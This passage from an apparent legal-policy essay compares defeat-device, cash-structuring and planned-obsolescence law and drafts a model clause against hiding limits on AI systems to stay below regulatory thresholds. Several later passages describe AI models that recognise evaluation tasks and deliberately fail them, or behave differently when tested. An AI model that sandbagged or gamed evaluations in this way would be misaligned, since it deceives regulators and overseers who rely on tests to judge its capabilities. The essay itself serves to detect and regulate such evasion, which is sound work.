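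The passenger-car definition adds an exception for emergency vehicles, to keep an ambulance from losing power on the way to a patient because its exhaust filter needs cleaning.

The EPA can test for defeat devices on driving patterns that differ from the standard ones. This makes it riskier to design a car around the published test, though it does not give the EPA a second set of emission limits. If the agency finds that the emission controls work less well outside the standard test, it can ask the manufacturer why.

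### The duty to declare control software

A manufacturer that applies for American approval of a vehicle must list every auxiliary emission control device in it, lawful or not, and state what each one senses and controls. If a device makes the emission controls less effective, the manufacturer must justify it and explain why it is not a defeat device.

The EPA proves a breach by comparing the application with the car's software. If the software cuts recirculation below a certain temperature and the application does not mention it, the declaration is incomplete. The agency does not need to measure the extra pollution, decide what counts as normal driving or show what anyone at the company knew or wanted.

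The EPA used this advantage against Fiat Chrysler. In January 2017 it accused the company of failing to declare at least eight devices in about 104,000 diesel Jeeps and Ram pickups. The agency was still investigating whether any of the eight were defeat devices. Fiat Chrysler agreed in 2019 to pay about $305 million in civil penalties, without admitting wrongdoing.

A company's failure to declare a setting can also be used as evidence of the setting's purpose. The claimants in the English litigation argued that Mercedes would have declared one of its exhaust-treatment settings to the EPA if it had really believed the engineering reason for that setting. Cockerill did not find the setting unlawful, but the argument shows how a declaration commits a company to an explanation before any dispute begins.

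The duty has weaknesses. A manufacturer could hide one suspicious device among hundreds of routine ones, or describe it vaguely. It can also be unclear where one device ends and the next begins. In the English case the claimants alleged about 40 devices, but Cockerill noted that the number depended on how they were grouped. Even with these weaknesses, the duty gives officials a list of devices to test.

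Some ways of escaping emissions rules need no declaration because anyone can see them. Yew and colleagues describe how Chrysler gave a car for the 2001 model year dimensions that classed it as a light truck, a category with less burdensome requirements than passenger cars. The EPA could measure the vehicle and change the classes if it objected, but measuring a Volkswagen's dimensions would not have revealed its second setting.

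### The European ban and the window from 15 to 33 °C

The EU's 2007 emissions regulation prohibits defeat devices and defines them in nearly the same words as American law. Its single definition covers an element of design that senses a parameter "for the purpose of" adjusting the emission controls and that makes them less effective in normal use. Lawyers later disagreed about whether "purpose" meant the device's engineering function or the aim of beating the test.

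The regulation has three exceptions. Two resemble the American exceptions for starting the engine and for conditions that the test substantially includes. The third allows a device needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and for the safe operation of the vehicle.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law, first considered the definition of a defeat device in December 2020, at the request of the French criminal courts. It ruled that software can be an element of design and that exhaust gas recirculation is part of the emission control system. It also ruled that a device that detects test conditions to improve the performance of the emission controls is a defeat device, even if the same improvement occasionally occurs on the road.

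The Court also interpreted engine protection narrowly. It held that "accident" meant something sudden and unforeseen, and that "damage" generally came from a sudden or violent cause. Engines gradually clog and age in ordinary use, so a manufacturer cannot turn down the emission controls to slow this. Only an immediate risk of damage that makes the car hazardous to drive can justify a defeat device.

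Volkswagen's new emission control software came before the Court on 14 July 2022. The company had installed it to replace the software that recognised the test, and the German vehicle authority had approved it. According to the CJEU's *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022), the new software kept NOx within the limits only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C. Beyond that range, exhaust gas recirculation fell steadily to zero. The software also reduced recirculation above 1,000 metres.

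The Court ruled that this software was in principle a prohibited defeat device, because temperatures below 15 °C are normal in the EU. Helping to protect the recirculation valve, its cooler and the particle filter was not enough to justify it. The manufacturer would have to show that the device was strictly necessary to prevent an immediate and serious hazard, and that no other technical solution existed when the authorities approved it. Even then, the exception could not cover a device that operated for most of the year under normal conditions, because the exception would apply more often than the ban.

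The Court left national courts to apply these conditions to the individual cars, and Volkswagen claimed that the ruling confirmed its software was legal. Software that reduced the controls on every cool day seems unlikely to have met the conditions in most of Europe.

In November 2022 the Court ruled on another version of Volkswagen's update, in a case confirming that environmental groups can challenge vehicle approvals. Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, CJEU confirms that an approved environmental association is entitled to challenge* reports that recirculation was fully effective only above 15 °C and ran at 85% between −9 and 11 °C. The Court held that even this 15% reduction made the software a defeat device. It added that a manufacturer cannot justify a device by citing high research costs, expensive parts or more frequent maintenance.

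### The English judgment of July 2026

In England, about 1.6 million owners sued a wide range of manufacturers over diesel cars, mostly sold between 2012 and 2018. None alleged that their cars contained Volkswagen's original device. The trial began in October 2025 and examined 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. Cockerill ruled mostly for the manufacturers on 10 July 2026.

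The owners argued that emission controls should work about as well in ordinary driving as in the test, unless one of the exceptions applied. Cockerill thought this would make almost every diesel car of the period unlawful. Even software that reduced recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point for a moment at −10 °C would be a prohibited device under their argument. Both sides accepted that manufacturers had no duty to meet the emission limits outside the test. But Cockerill recognised that some manufacturers' arguments came close to giving them "carte blanche" as long as their cars passed the test.

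She decided that a defeat device must sense the test, or conditions close to it, and that its purpose must be to make the controls work better there than in other driving. A court judges that purpose objectively, from how the device works. Crown Office Chambers (2026), whose barristers acted for Renault, calls this an "objective intention" to subvert the test.

Cockerill was free to depart from the EU ruling of July 2022 because it came after Brexit, whereas the ruling of December 2020 still bound her. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) explains that she thought the 2022 ruling rested on a factual error by the Austrian court that had referred the case, and that its legal reasoning was flawed. She also disagreed with the CJEU about when a device is justified.

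| Question | CJEU | English High Court |
|---|---|---|
| Must the device be aimed at the test? | No | Yes |
| Does "engine" include the recirculation system? | No | Yes |
| Must the device serve both engine protection and safe operation? | Yes | No, either is enough |
| Can the exception cover a device that works most of the year? | No | Yes |
| Is a device unjustified if another technical solution existed? | Yes | Not automatically |

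Two devices met her definition. The Mercedes device kept the engine coolant cooler than usual. The owners said this delayed other software that would have reduced recirculation as the engine warmed up. The device worked only within certain temperature and load ranges, and a timer switched it off. The official test lasted 1,180 seconds and allowed engine starting temperatures from 20 °C to 30 °C. The timer ran for 1,600 seconds at the lower temperature and about 1,300 at the higher.

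Mercedes pointed out that 1,600 seconds was seven minutes longer than the test and that the device had also worked in a road test. But it called none of its engineers as witnesses and gave no convincing reason for the timer. It had disclosed more than 670,000 documents, but by its own count only 150 reached the trial bundles. Cockerill inferred the device's purpose largely from its design. Mercedes had removed the device in a December 2015 software update, according to the High Court's official summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026).

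The Peugeot-Citroën device split the main injection of fuel in two when seven conditions were met at once, as they were in the motorway part of the test. Mr Justice Constable (2026) recounts in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, a later ruling in the same litigation, that its primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot. In a test drive on the road, it operated for only one second. Cockerill found that it gave its greatest benefit in the official test and was therefore a defeat device, even though its main purpose was legitimate.

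Under this definition, purpose matters more than effect. The Mercedes device was unlawful even though NOx emissions did not change materially when engineers disabled it and repeated the official test. Some Renault and Nissan software weakened the emission controls in normal driving but was lawful because it was not aimed at the test. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm representing the owners, counts three of the 20 sample cars as having prohibited devices. Constable reports that, by the owners' count, the number would have been 12 if Cockerill had accepted their interpretation.

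The owners won one important point when Cockerill held that people who buy a car with a prohibited device can sue the manufacturer for damages, even though the regulation does not expressly say so. But a prohibited device does not automatically put the seller in breach of contract, so owners who claim breach will need more evidence.

In August Constable refused to postpone the trial on compensation from Mercedes, due to begin on 26 October, but paused the claims against the other lead manufacturers while the owners sought permission to appeal. If they get permission, an appeal court could move English law closer to the EU's position.

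### Who has to justify a device

When the EPA investigates a possible defeat device, the manufacturer "must show to EPA's satisfaction" that its design does not unnecessarily weaken the emission controls in normal driving, according to the current rule as reproduced by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance material. The company knows why its engineers chose a setting, and the regulator can withhold approval until it gets a good explanation.

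In English civil cases, the owners must prove on the balance of probabilities that a device exists and, if the case depends on its effect, that it makes the controls less effective. Cockerill said that calculations from the software are unlikely to prove an effect without road or laboratory tests. The manufacturer must then prove that an exception applies. If it makes a plausible case that the device prevents damage, and the owners reply that better technology would have made the device unnecessary, the owners must prove that the technology was available.

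In a criminal case the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, including any knowledge or intent it requires, so showing that a car pollutes more on the road than in tests is not enough to convict an engineer of fraud. English law sometimes requires a defendant to prove an exception, but only on the balance of probabilities, and courts limit such rules to protect the presumption of innocence. Because Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States, no jury there had to decide whether the company could have justified its device.

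The same software could therefore be refused approval and make its maker liable for damages without leading to a conviction. That difference is reasonable, because refusing approval delays a product until the company explains it, whereas a conviction may send someone to prison.

### What would stand in for the test and the road

Suppose the company with the 30-minute cap applies it to testers and customers alike. The cap does not detect who is using the model, and the product performs the same for both groups, so it would not be a defeat device in Cockerill's sense. It would become one if the software recognised a regulator's account and applied the cap only to that account.

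For a general-purpose AI model, the closest equivalent to a laboratory emissions test would be a written evaluation procedure that fixed every setting affecting the score. A regulator can publish the driving pattern for an emissions test and the test stays useful, because a car still has to burn fuel to follow it. But if a regulator publishes AI tasks, developers may train a model on the answers, or train it to recognise the tasks and fail them.

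Keeping the tasks secret and changing them often would make both harder, but it would also remove a useful kind of evidence. Cockerill could find the Mercedes timer suspicious because everybody knew that the test lasted 1,180 seconds. A court could not notice a similar coincidence in an AI system if the test's length and content changed every few months.

Records of customers' requests and settings could serve as the equivalent of normal driving. An inspector could also buy an ordinary account and run the same tasks on it. This comparison would work well for a coding assistant that became faster or more careful whenever it recognised a benchmark.

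A test based on normal use would work badly for dangerous AI abilities. NOx harms people through millions of ordinary journeys, so it makes sense to judge a car by ordinary driving. The worst harm from an AI model may come from one determined user in a million, whose requests look nothing like normal use. For these abilities, the elicitation standard in the EU's Code of Practice is a better guide.

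Even normal driving was difficult to define. The English court spent about a week hearing expert evidence on climate and driving habits. Cockerill's fallback definition covered temperatures from 3 to 30 °C, altitudes up to 600 metres and up to 95% of a car's range of engine speed and torque. A general-purpose model may translate a letter, write software and advise on chemistry within an hour, and no physical measurement such as temperature separates its normal uses from its unusual ones.

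Evaluators with access to an AI system do have one advantage over the experts in the English case, because they can run identical copies of the system thousands of times, with a filter on and off. The experts had to test ageing cars in spring weather, and repeated laboratory tests of the same car could differ by 10% in either direction. For many of the alleged devices, no test isolated the effect on emissions. If an operator had fitted an AI system with a filter that weakened answers during tests, the filter's effect would be easier to prove than that of most engine software.

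The comparison is weakest for behaviour that a model has learned. Volkswagen's engineers wrote instructions that other engineers could later find and read. If a model underperforms in tests without its developer intending it, there are no such instructions, and the behaviour is spread across billions of parameters. Under a definition like Cockerill's, a court would struggle to find a purpose in that design. A definition like the American one could cover the behaviour because of its effect, but only if a court accepted that learned behaviour was an "element of design".

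A duty to declare control software would have the same limit, because an operator cannot declare a habit of its model that it has not discovered. The operator can list the filters, routing rules, hidden instructions and account settings that its staff have written. The hidden limit on Fable 5 would have belonged on such a list, whatever Anthropic's reason for it.

The exceptions do not transfer easily to AI systems either. Emission controls protect the public, so a manufacturer must justify turning them down. With AI systems, the limit itself is often meant to protect the public. A filter against cyberattacks, for example, should always run, so the CJEU's objection to a device that operates most of the time would make no sense for it. The court's refusal to accept cost and convenience as "protection" is easier to apply. A developer could not excuse a low score by saying that it had cut the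 test short to save computing power.

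## Cash deposits and slowed iPhones: two laws that changed what must be proved

Lady Justice Cockerill inferred the purpose of the Mercedes timer largely from its design. American juries similarly infer a bank customer's purpose from repeated cash deposits of $9,000. In 1994 Congress decided that prosecutors had to prove too much about what such customers were thinking, and removed one element of the offence. France made a similar change in 2021 to its offence of deliberately shortening a product's life. In 2020 Apple had settled a French case over slowed iPhones without any finding that it had committed that offence.

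### The $10,000 report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government, which uses the reports to look for laundered money and unpaid tax. The $10,000 figure is a trigger threshold, since customers may lawfully deposit any amount of cash. But customers decide how much to deposit, so they can affect whether the bank has to file a report.

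Banks add up a customer's cash transactions for the day, so splitting $18,000 between two tellers in one morning should not prevent a report, but splitting it between two days or two banks can. Until 1986 prosecutors had to charge customers who did this under general laws, such as the one on false statements, and some courts rejected the charges because no law told customers not to split their money. Congress then created the offence of "structuring". The current provision in the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements".

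### Ratzlaf's gambling debt

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) arose from a blackjack debt. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000, and a week later he brought in $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it had to report cash payments over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check, which a bank sells and guarantees, without a report. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks told him they also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought checks for $9,500 each from different banks and used them to pay $76,000 of the debt.

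Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the money to avoid the reports, and the government did not claim that the cash came from crime. The two sides disputed whether prosecutors also had to prove he knew that splitting it was illegal. One section of the law prohibited structuring, and another set the punishment for "willfully violating" the prohibition. The trial judge told the jury that it did not matter whether Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, and the jury convicted him.

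The Supreme Court reversed the conviction 5–4. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that the offence already required a purpose of evading the report, so "willfully" would add nothing unless it meant knowing that structuring was unlawful. She also denied that structuring was so obviously wrong that anyone would know it was illegal. Her example was a small business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to lower her risk of a tax audit. The government had conceded at the hearing that it could prosecute such an owner.

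Justice Harry Blackmun, in dissent, replied that "willfully" normally means that people know what they are doing, not that they know it is illegal. Anyone who splits cash to avoid a report knows that the law regulates large cash transactions, and so has little reason to claim surprise. Ginsburg had compared structuring with lawful tax planning, such as making one gift on 31 December and another the next day. Blackmun answered that legislators expect people to plan around tax thresholds, whereas someone who avoids a cash report deprives the government of the information the rule was meant to produce. His argument would apply equally to an AI threshold set mainly so that a regulator learns that a powerful model exists.

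Blackmun also predicted that the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible, but Ginsburg thought juries could infer knowledge of the law from a defendant's conduct, as they already did for similar offences. In *United States v. Simon* (1996), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, applied the Supreme Court's test and still upheld the conviction of a stockbroker who had made 14 deposits totalling more than $130,000 in about a week. But Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Ismail* reports that another appeals court threw out a conviction that year because the government had not proved that the defendant knew structuring was unlawful.

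### What Congress removed and what it kept

Congress responded with an amendment that took effect on 23 September 1994, a little over eight months after the ruling. It gave structuring its own penalty clause and left out the word "willfully". In March, Representative Neal of North Carolina had told the House that under the proposed amendment the government would "need only prove" that a defendant had structured transactions intending to evade the reports, according to the Congressional Record's *General Leave* (1994). The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

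The Second Circuit's *United States v. MacPherson* (2005) sets out what prosecutors must still prove beyond reasonable doubt:

- The defendant engaged in acts of structuring.
- The defendant knew that the banks had a legal duty to report cash transactions over $10,000.
- The defendant intended to evade that reporting requirement.

Prosecutors do not have to prove that the money came from crime, or why the defendant wanted to avoid a report. In an earlier case, a man argued that he was hiding money from his former wife, not the government, and the court considered this irrelevant.

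The law therefore distinguishes purpose from motive. Suppose two shopkeepers each deposit $9,500 at a time. One does so because her insurance covers no more than $10,000 of cash in the shop. She commits no offence, even if she knows about the reporting threshold, because she is not trying to prevent a report. The other does so because he worries that burglars might learn of a report. His motive is innocent, but he is deliberately preventing the report, and since 1994 that has been enough to convict him.

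### When a pattern of deposits is enough

William MacPherson, a New York police officer who also owned rental property, deposited $258,100 in cash at three banks between September 2000 and January 2001. He made 32 deposits, none over $10,000, and 23 of them were between $9,000 and $9,200. On six days he deposited exactly $9,000 at each of the three banks. Nobody testified that he knew banks had to report cash transactions over $10,000, or that he wanted to avoid those reports. A jury convicted him, the trial judge overturned the verdict for lack of evidence, and the appeals court restored it.

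The court gave weight to the inconvenience of making 32 deposits. MacPherson apparently already had the cash and could have deposited it all in one visit, so the obvious explanation for the separate deposits was the $10,000 reporting threshold. His bank had also reported four large withdrawals he made in 1998 and 1999, which suggested that he knew the rule. But the court held that a pattern of deposits can be enough by itself for a jury to infer both knowledge and intent.

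A sudden change of plan can be just as revealing. In a case the court cited, a bank customer named Gibbons asked for a single check for more than $52,000. When the bank said it would have to report such a large cash transaction, he asked for six smaller checks instead.

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Taylor* (2016) shows what does not count as a pattern. Dewey Taylor, who ran a liquor store in Buffalo, split cash deposits of more than $10,000 on seven occasions in 20 months. He might put $9,700 into the store's account and $1,000 into his own. But he generally handed both deposits to the same teller within minutes, and the credit union's policy was to add them together and file a report. In the same period he made 17 single deposits of more than $10,000, two of them for $10,100. The court reversed his structuring convictions because someone trying to avoid reports would be unlikely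 to behave this way.

Prosecutors had picked out the seven occasions that looked suspicious, but a court can judge a pattern only if it also sees the deposits that don't fit it.

### Ordinary businesses with deposits under the line

A shop that takes in $3,000 a day and goes to the bank every third day will deposit about $9,000 each time, even if its owner has never heard of the reporting rule. A computer search for deposits just under $10,000 would flag the shop as well as MacPherson. One way to tell them apart is to see what happens when business improves. If takings rise to $4,000 a day, an owner who isn't thinking about the $10,000 threshold will start depositing $12,000.

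Federal agents often seized the money before asking such questions. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found 231 cases in which the government had kept money from lawful sources, totaling $17.1 million. Investigators had relied mainly on patterns of deposits to justify the seizures, and usually interviewed the owners afterwards. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, but in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanations.

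These were mostly civil cases against the money, with a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial. The government needed probable cause to seize an account, and then had to show that a violation was more likely than not. The law still required it to prove knowledge and intent, but an owner who had lost a small business's working capital might well settle before anyone tested the evidence.

The audit does not show that all 231 owners were innocent of structuring, because even a grocer whose income is entirely lawful breaks the law by splitting deposits to avoid a report. Some owners may never have had that aim, while others had it but were hiding no other crime. A stricter test of purpose would protect only the owners who lacked the aim. The objection to pursuing the others is that Congress wrote the law to catch money launderers and tax evaders, and the IRS used it against people who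 were neither.

The reforms limited enforcement and left the offence unchanged. Since October 2014, IRS policy has been not to seize money in cases involving only lawful funds, unless the circumstances are exceptional. Investigations that led to civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. In 2019 Congress went further and barred the IRS from seizing money for structuring unless the money came from an illegal source or the owner was concealing another crime.

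The $10,000 reporting threshold has not changed since the 1970s, when that sum was worth roughly $80,000 in 2026 money. As prices rise, more ordinary takings come close to it. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill that would raise it to $30,000 and require an adjustment for inflation every five years. In June 2026, a letter published by the House Financial Services Committee (2026) expressed deep disappointment that the Treasury had left the reporting thresholds out of a proposed new rule. The Treasury official responsible for the reports said in July that her department might still raise the thresholds, according to Roland (2026) in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*.

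### Why Apple slowed older iPhones

A worn phone battery is worse at supplying sudden bursts of power. If the processor needs more power than the battery can deliver, the voltage drops and the phone shuts down, even when the screen shows plenty of charge. In 2017 Apple released iOS updates that reduced these shutdowns by limiting the processor's peak speed on iPhones with worn batteries. The limit could also make the phones noticeably slower.

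Apple had not told users that the updates could do this or, as the payments news site PYMNTS points out, that a new battery would restore the speed, so some may have bought a new phone when they needed only a battery. Users also could not go back to the earlier software. In December 2017 the maker of a speed-testing program published scores that fell into separate clusters after the updates, which suggested that software was slowing some phones. Apple confirmed the practice within days, apologised and cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29. It later added a setting to turn the slowdown off.

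| Place and year | Amount | Basis of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2018 | €10 million fine | Unfair commercial practices, including updates without adequate warning |
| France, 2020 | €25 million settlement | Misleading omission |
| US customers, 2020 | $310 million to $500 million settlement | Slowing customers' phones without permission |
| 33 US states and the District of Columbia, 2020 | $113 million settlement | Misleading customers about the batteries and the slowdown |

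Apple denied wrongdoing in the American settlements. None of these outcomes depended on proving what many customers suspected, that Apple had slowed the phones to sell new ones. Its stated reason was plausible, because the slowdown did prevent shutdowns. But Apple could have told users about the slowdown and still prevented shutdowns, and the cases in Italy and France focused on what it had told them.

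### Why France did not punish planned obsolescence

The French case began with a complaint by HOP, a group that campaigns against planned obsolescence, according to Bird & Bird's *Apple's software update branded as instance of unfair commercial practice*. France had made planned obsolescence a crime in 2015, defining it as the use of techniques by which the company that puts a product on the market aims to deliberately shorten the product's lifespan so that it is replaced more often. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of €300,000, which a court can raise to 5% of the company's average annual turnover.

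A prosecutor therefore had to prove both that the company wanted the product to wear out sooner and that it wanted this so that customers would buy replacements. Apple could answer both points by saying that the slowdown kept old phones usable for longer, since a slow phone is better than one that turns itself off. A prosecutor would probably have needed internal documents to prove that Apple aimed to sell new phones.

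The consumer authority, the DGCCRF, pursued a claim that was easier to prove. According to Jones Day's *Apple Settles with French Authorities over €25 Million Fine* (2020), it objected to Apple's failure to tell users what the updates would do, not to the reduced performance itself. French law treats this as a misleading commercial practice by omission. As under the FTC's deception law, the authority did not have to prove a hidden motive. It had to show that Apple had left out information that mattered to customers' decisions, and the missing warning was easy to establish.

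Apple settled with the Paris prosecutor's agreement, paying €25 million and publishing a notice on its website for a month. HOP's founders called the result a historic victory over "ready-to-rubbish practices", according to Fortune (2020). But the settlement included no finding that Apple had tried to shorten the life of its phones, and no court considered the question because there was no trial.

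### The 2021 wording and the EU rules of 2026

In November 2021 France amended the offence as part of a law on the environmental effects of digital technology. The new text drops the words about increasing the replacement rate and states that the techniques can include software. A prosecutor must still prove that the company aimed to deliberately reduce the product's lifespan, but no longer has to prove that it wanted to sell replacements.

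The amendment would help against a manufacturer whose engineers had written that a part should fail after three years but had not written why. It would probably have made little difference to the iPhone case, because Apple's explanation contradicts the aim that prosecutors must still prove. A court would also have to decide whether slowing a phone shortens its lifespan.

Prosecutions have been rare. In December 2022 Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into Apple after another complaint from HOP, this time over software that can restrict repairs with unofficial parts. By early 2025 no conviction for planned obsolescence was publicly known under either version of the law, even though the newer version had removed one of the two aims prosecutors had to prove.

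EU consumer rules that apply from 27 September 2026 depend less on a company's aims. Directive 2024/825 adds several practices to the list of those that EU law treats as unfair in all circumstances, so an authority does not have to show that they affected customers' decisions. One of these practices is withholding from customers that a software update will make a device work less well. This closely describes what Apple did in 2017, and its wish to prevent shutdowns would be no defence. "Withholding" presumably means that the company knew, so a manufacturer that was unaware of a fault in its update might not be liable.

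The directive also bans traders from advertising a product that contains a feature introduced to limit its durability, if information about the feature and its effects is available to them. The words "introduced to limit" mean that someone must still have intended the feature to limit durability, but that person need not be the advertiser. A shop with access to that information could break the rule by promoting a printer designed to fail early, whether or not it approved of the design.

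### Which layer of intent to remove

| What a prosecutor must prove | Structuring under *Ratzlaf* | Structuring since September 1994 | French offence, 2015 to 2021 | French offence since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate aim | Prevent the report | Prevent the report | Shorten the product's life | Shorten the product's life |
| Further aim | None | None | Sell more replacements | None |
| Knowledge of the reporting duty | Yes | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply |
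| Knowledge that the conduct is illegal | Yes | No | No | No |

Congress removed the need to prove that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, and France removed the need to prove a second purpose, but both still require proof of the immediate aim. Without that requirement, the American offence would cover the shopkeeper with limited insurance, and the French one would cover any manufacturer that chose a cheaper, less durable part.

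Removing one intent requirement helps prosecutors only if they can prove the one that remains. The American change was more useful to them because a jury can infer the depositor's aim from the deposits, since splitting a lump sum takes effort and often has no other likely explanation. Intent is harder to infer from a design that shortens a product's life, because the design usually has some other benefit, such as a lower price or a thinner case.

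In this respect, the 30-minute cap is more like the iPhone software than MacPherson's deposits, because it also reduces the company's computing bill. Under a rule modelled on today's structuring law, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company knew about the threshold and set the cap to stay below it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the company knew this was illegal, or show whether it disliked audits because of their cost, the delay or what they might reveal.

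Knowledge of illegality would matter less for a large AI developer than it did for Ratzlaf. In *MacPherson* the court thought that a police officer with a real estate licence had probably understood the reports, and a company with a general counsel would find it even harder to plead ignorance of a major AI law. The main dispute would be over the purpose of the cap, and repeated choices would be better evidence of that purpose than one setting. A developer that trained five models in a row with between 9.5 and 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, would look like MacPherson. If it had also trained several models above the threshold in the same years and accepted the extra duties each time, it would look more like Taylor.

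Neither the American nor the French text specifies how to treat a defendant with two immediate aims. With the 30-minute cap, a prosecutor could prove that the company wanted to avoid the audits without disproving that it also wanted the smaller bill.

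## Drafting and enforcing a rule

A rule for AI would need to specify how to treat an operator who limits a system both to suppress its capability and to save money, because many limits also save money. European and British legislators have written clauses to stop people escaping a threshold or a category, and a drafter could borrow from both.

### Article 80 and the exemption it guards

The EU AI Act normally treats AI systems in listed fields, including education, employment and credit, as high-risk, and their providers then have heavy duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it has no material influence on decisions. To qualify, the system must not profile people, and it must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for departures from a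 person's usual decisions, or prepare material for someone else's assessment.

A program that checks whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern could be exempt, but one that proposes the marks probably could not, even if a teacher has to confirm them. However, the provider itself decides whether its system is exempt, which Yew and colleagues call a "self-grading loophole". They also describe how a company could add a human "veneer", a person free to ignore the system's advice, and then argue that the product is not an AI system. A company could use the same arrangement to claim that its system has no material influence, although people tend to rely too heavily on such advice.

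According to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 80*, a national authority must evaluate a system when it has sufficient reason to doubt the provider's judgement that the system is exempt from the high-risk requirements. If the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to comply by a deadline, and the provider must correct every such system it has made available in the EU. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine. The provider's motive matters only under paragraph 7, which imposes a fine if the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements, however quickly it then complies.

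According to an annotated edition of *Article 80*, the article applies from 2 August 2026. Authorities can do little with it yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus that amended the AI Act in July, postponed the high-risk requirements for the listed fields until 2 December 2027. The omnibus did not change Article 80 itself.

The new date also gives providers a reason to withhold major improvements. A system already on the market by then is exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider that withheld an improvement to keep this exemption would not have misclassified the system, so Article 80 would not apply.

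The omnibus also reduced the information that providers must register about the systems they exempt. The Commission had proposed ending this registration duty, but Parliament and the Council kept a simpler version, Cobalt reports. The omnibus deleted two items from the registration form, including a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, so the public can still see which condition a provider relies on but no longer why the provider thinks its system meets it. Providers must still write down their assessment before selling the system and show it to authorities on request.

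### Splitting a platform and avoiding a tax

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 places duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest online platforms. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, among other conditions, its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company whose messaging app has 60 million users could try to avoid this by relaunching it as two apps with 30 million each. Article 13 forbids companies to split a service "in order to circumvent" the thresholds, and the Commission can still designate a company that does so as a gatekeeper. The Commission can also demand any information it needs to decide whether a company has done this.

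Article 13's most useful feature for AI is that a company gains nothing by splitting its service. Once the Commission has shown what the company did, it can treat the company as if the service were still whole. The article also forbids gatekeepers to degrade a service for users who exercise their rights under the Act, so EU law already contains a ban on making a digital product worse for a regulatory reason.

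Britain's general anti-avoidance rule, in the Finance Act 2013, sets out how to treat mixed motives, which neither Article 80 nor Article 13 does. It applies if it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was the main purpose of an arrangement, "or one of the main purposes", so it can apply even when the arrangement also had a genuine commercial aim. Because this test alone would cover much ordinary tax planning, the arrangement must also be abusive, meaning that nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action under the tax rules concerned. The tax authority has to prove this, and must first obtain an opinion from an independent panel. If it succeeds, it cancels the advantage, and since 2016 it has also been able to charge a penalty of 60% of the advantage's value.

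The test for abuse uses the word "reasonable" twice because respectable advisers may disagree about an arrangement, and the rule is not meant to cover such cases. A court asks what the law's principles and policy were and whether the arrangement exploited a shortcoming in the law. For AI, a court would ask what risk a threshold addresses.

### A model clause

The clause below is illustrative and omits much that a statute would need. It combines Article 80's separation of correction from punishment, the Digital Markets Act's rule that a manoeuvre does not change the classification, and the British test for mixed motives.

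1. **Covered limit.** A covered limit is any measure or test condition that makes an AI system do less, or appear able to do less, and that its operator could undo using no more than 1% of the original training compute.
2. **Threshold.** This clause applies if the system would reach a threshold for extra duties without the covered limit.
3. **Prohibited purpose and effect.** (a) An operator must not hide a covered limit from the regulator if one of the main purposes of the limit is to keep the system below the threshold. (b) Whatever the purpose, the regulator must classify the system as if the limit were absent, unless the limit durably reduces the risk that the threshold addresses.
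4. **Permitted grounds.** A limit does not have the prohibited purpose if the operator would have set it at the same level without the threshold, for reasons of safety, capacity, cost, law or contract.
5. **Disclosure.** An operator that relies on being below the threshold must give the regulator a list of the covered limits that affect its result, its reason for each, and all its test results, including at least one obtained without those limits.
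6. **Burden of proof.** The regulator must prove that an undisclosed limit kept the system below the threshold. The operator must then prove a permitted ground on the balance of probabilities.
7. **Sanction.** An operator that breaches part 5 pays up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. If it also breaches part 3(a), it pays up to 3%, and the extra duties apply from the day it set the limit.

**Covered limit.** The 1% figure roughly matches the most compute developers normally spend on fine-tuning. It covers filters, time caps, refusal training and most attempts to overwrite what a model has learned, because an operator can undo these with little compute. It excludes models that developers made small from the start. The main alternative is to cover every design choice, including size. That would reach a developer that planned its whole training run around a legal threshold, but it would also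 require every developer to justify its parameters and data to a regulator. The Commission can already designate a capable model below the compute threshold without asking why it is small.

Part 2 requires somebody to estimate what the system could do without the limit. A legislature could avoid that by covering every system that scores within a fixed margin below the threshold. This would be simple to apply, but a company could escape the rule by reducing its system's score further. If the threshold were 50% on a set of hacking tasks and the margin were ten percentage points, the rule would cover a system whose score was cut from 60% to 45%, but not one whose score was cut from 60% to 35%.

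**Purpose and effect.** A clause based only on purpose, like the American law on cash deposits, would punish a company even if it had told the regulator everything, while a clause based only on effect would fine companies for ordinary cost-saving. Part 3 uses effect to decide which duties apply and uses purpose only to decide whether the larger fine applies. Requiring that avoiding the threshold be the sole purpose would protect more companies that acted honestly, but almost any operator could then escape the larger fine by pointing to a smaller computing bill.

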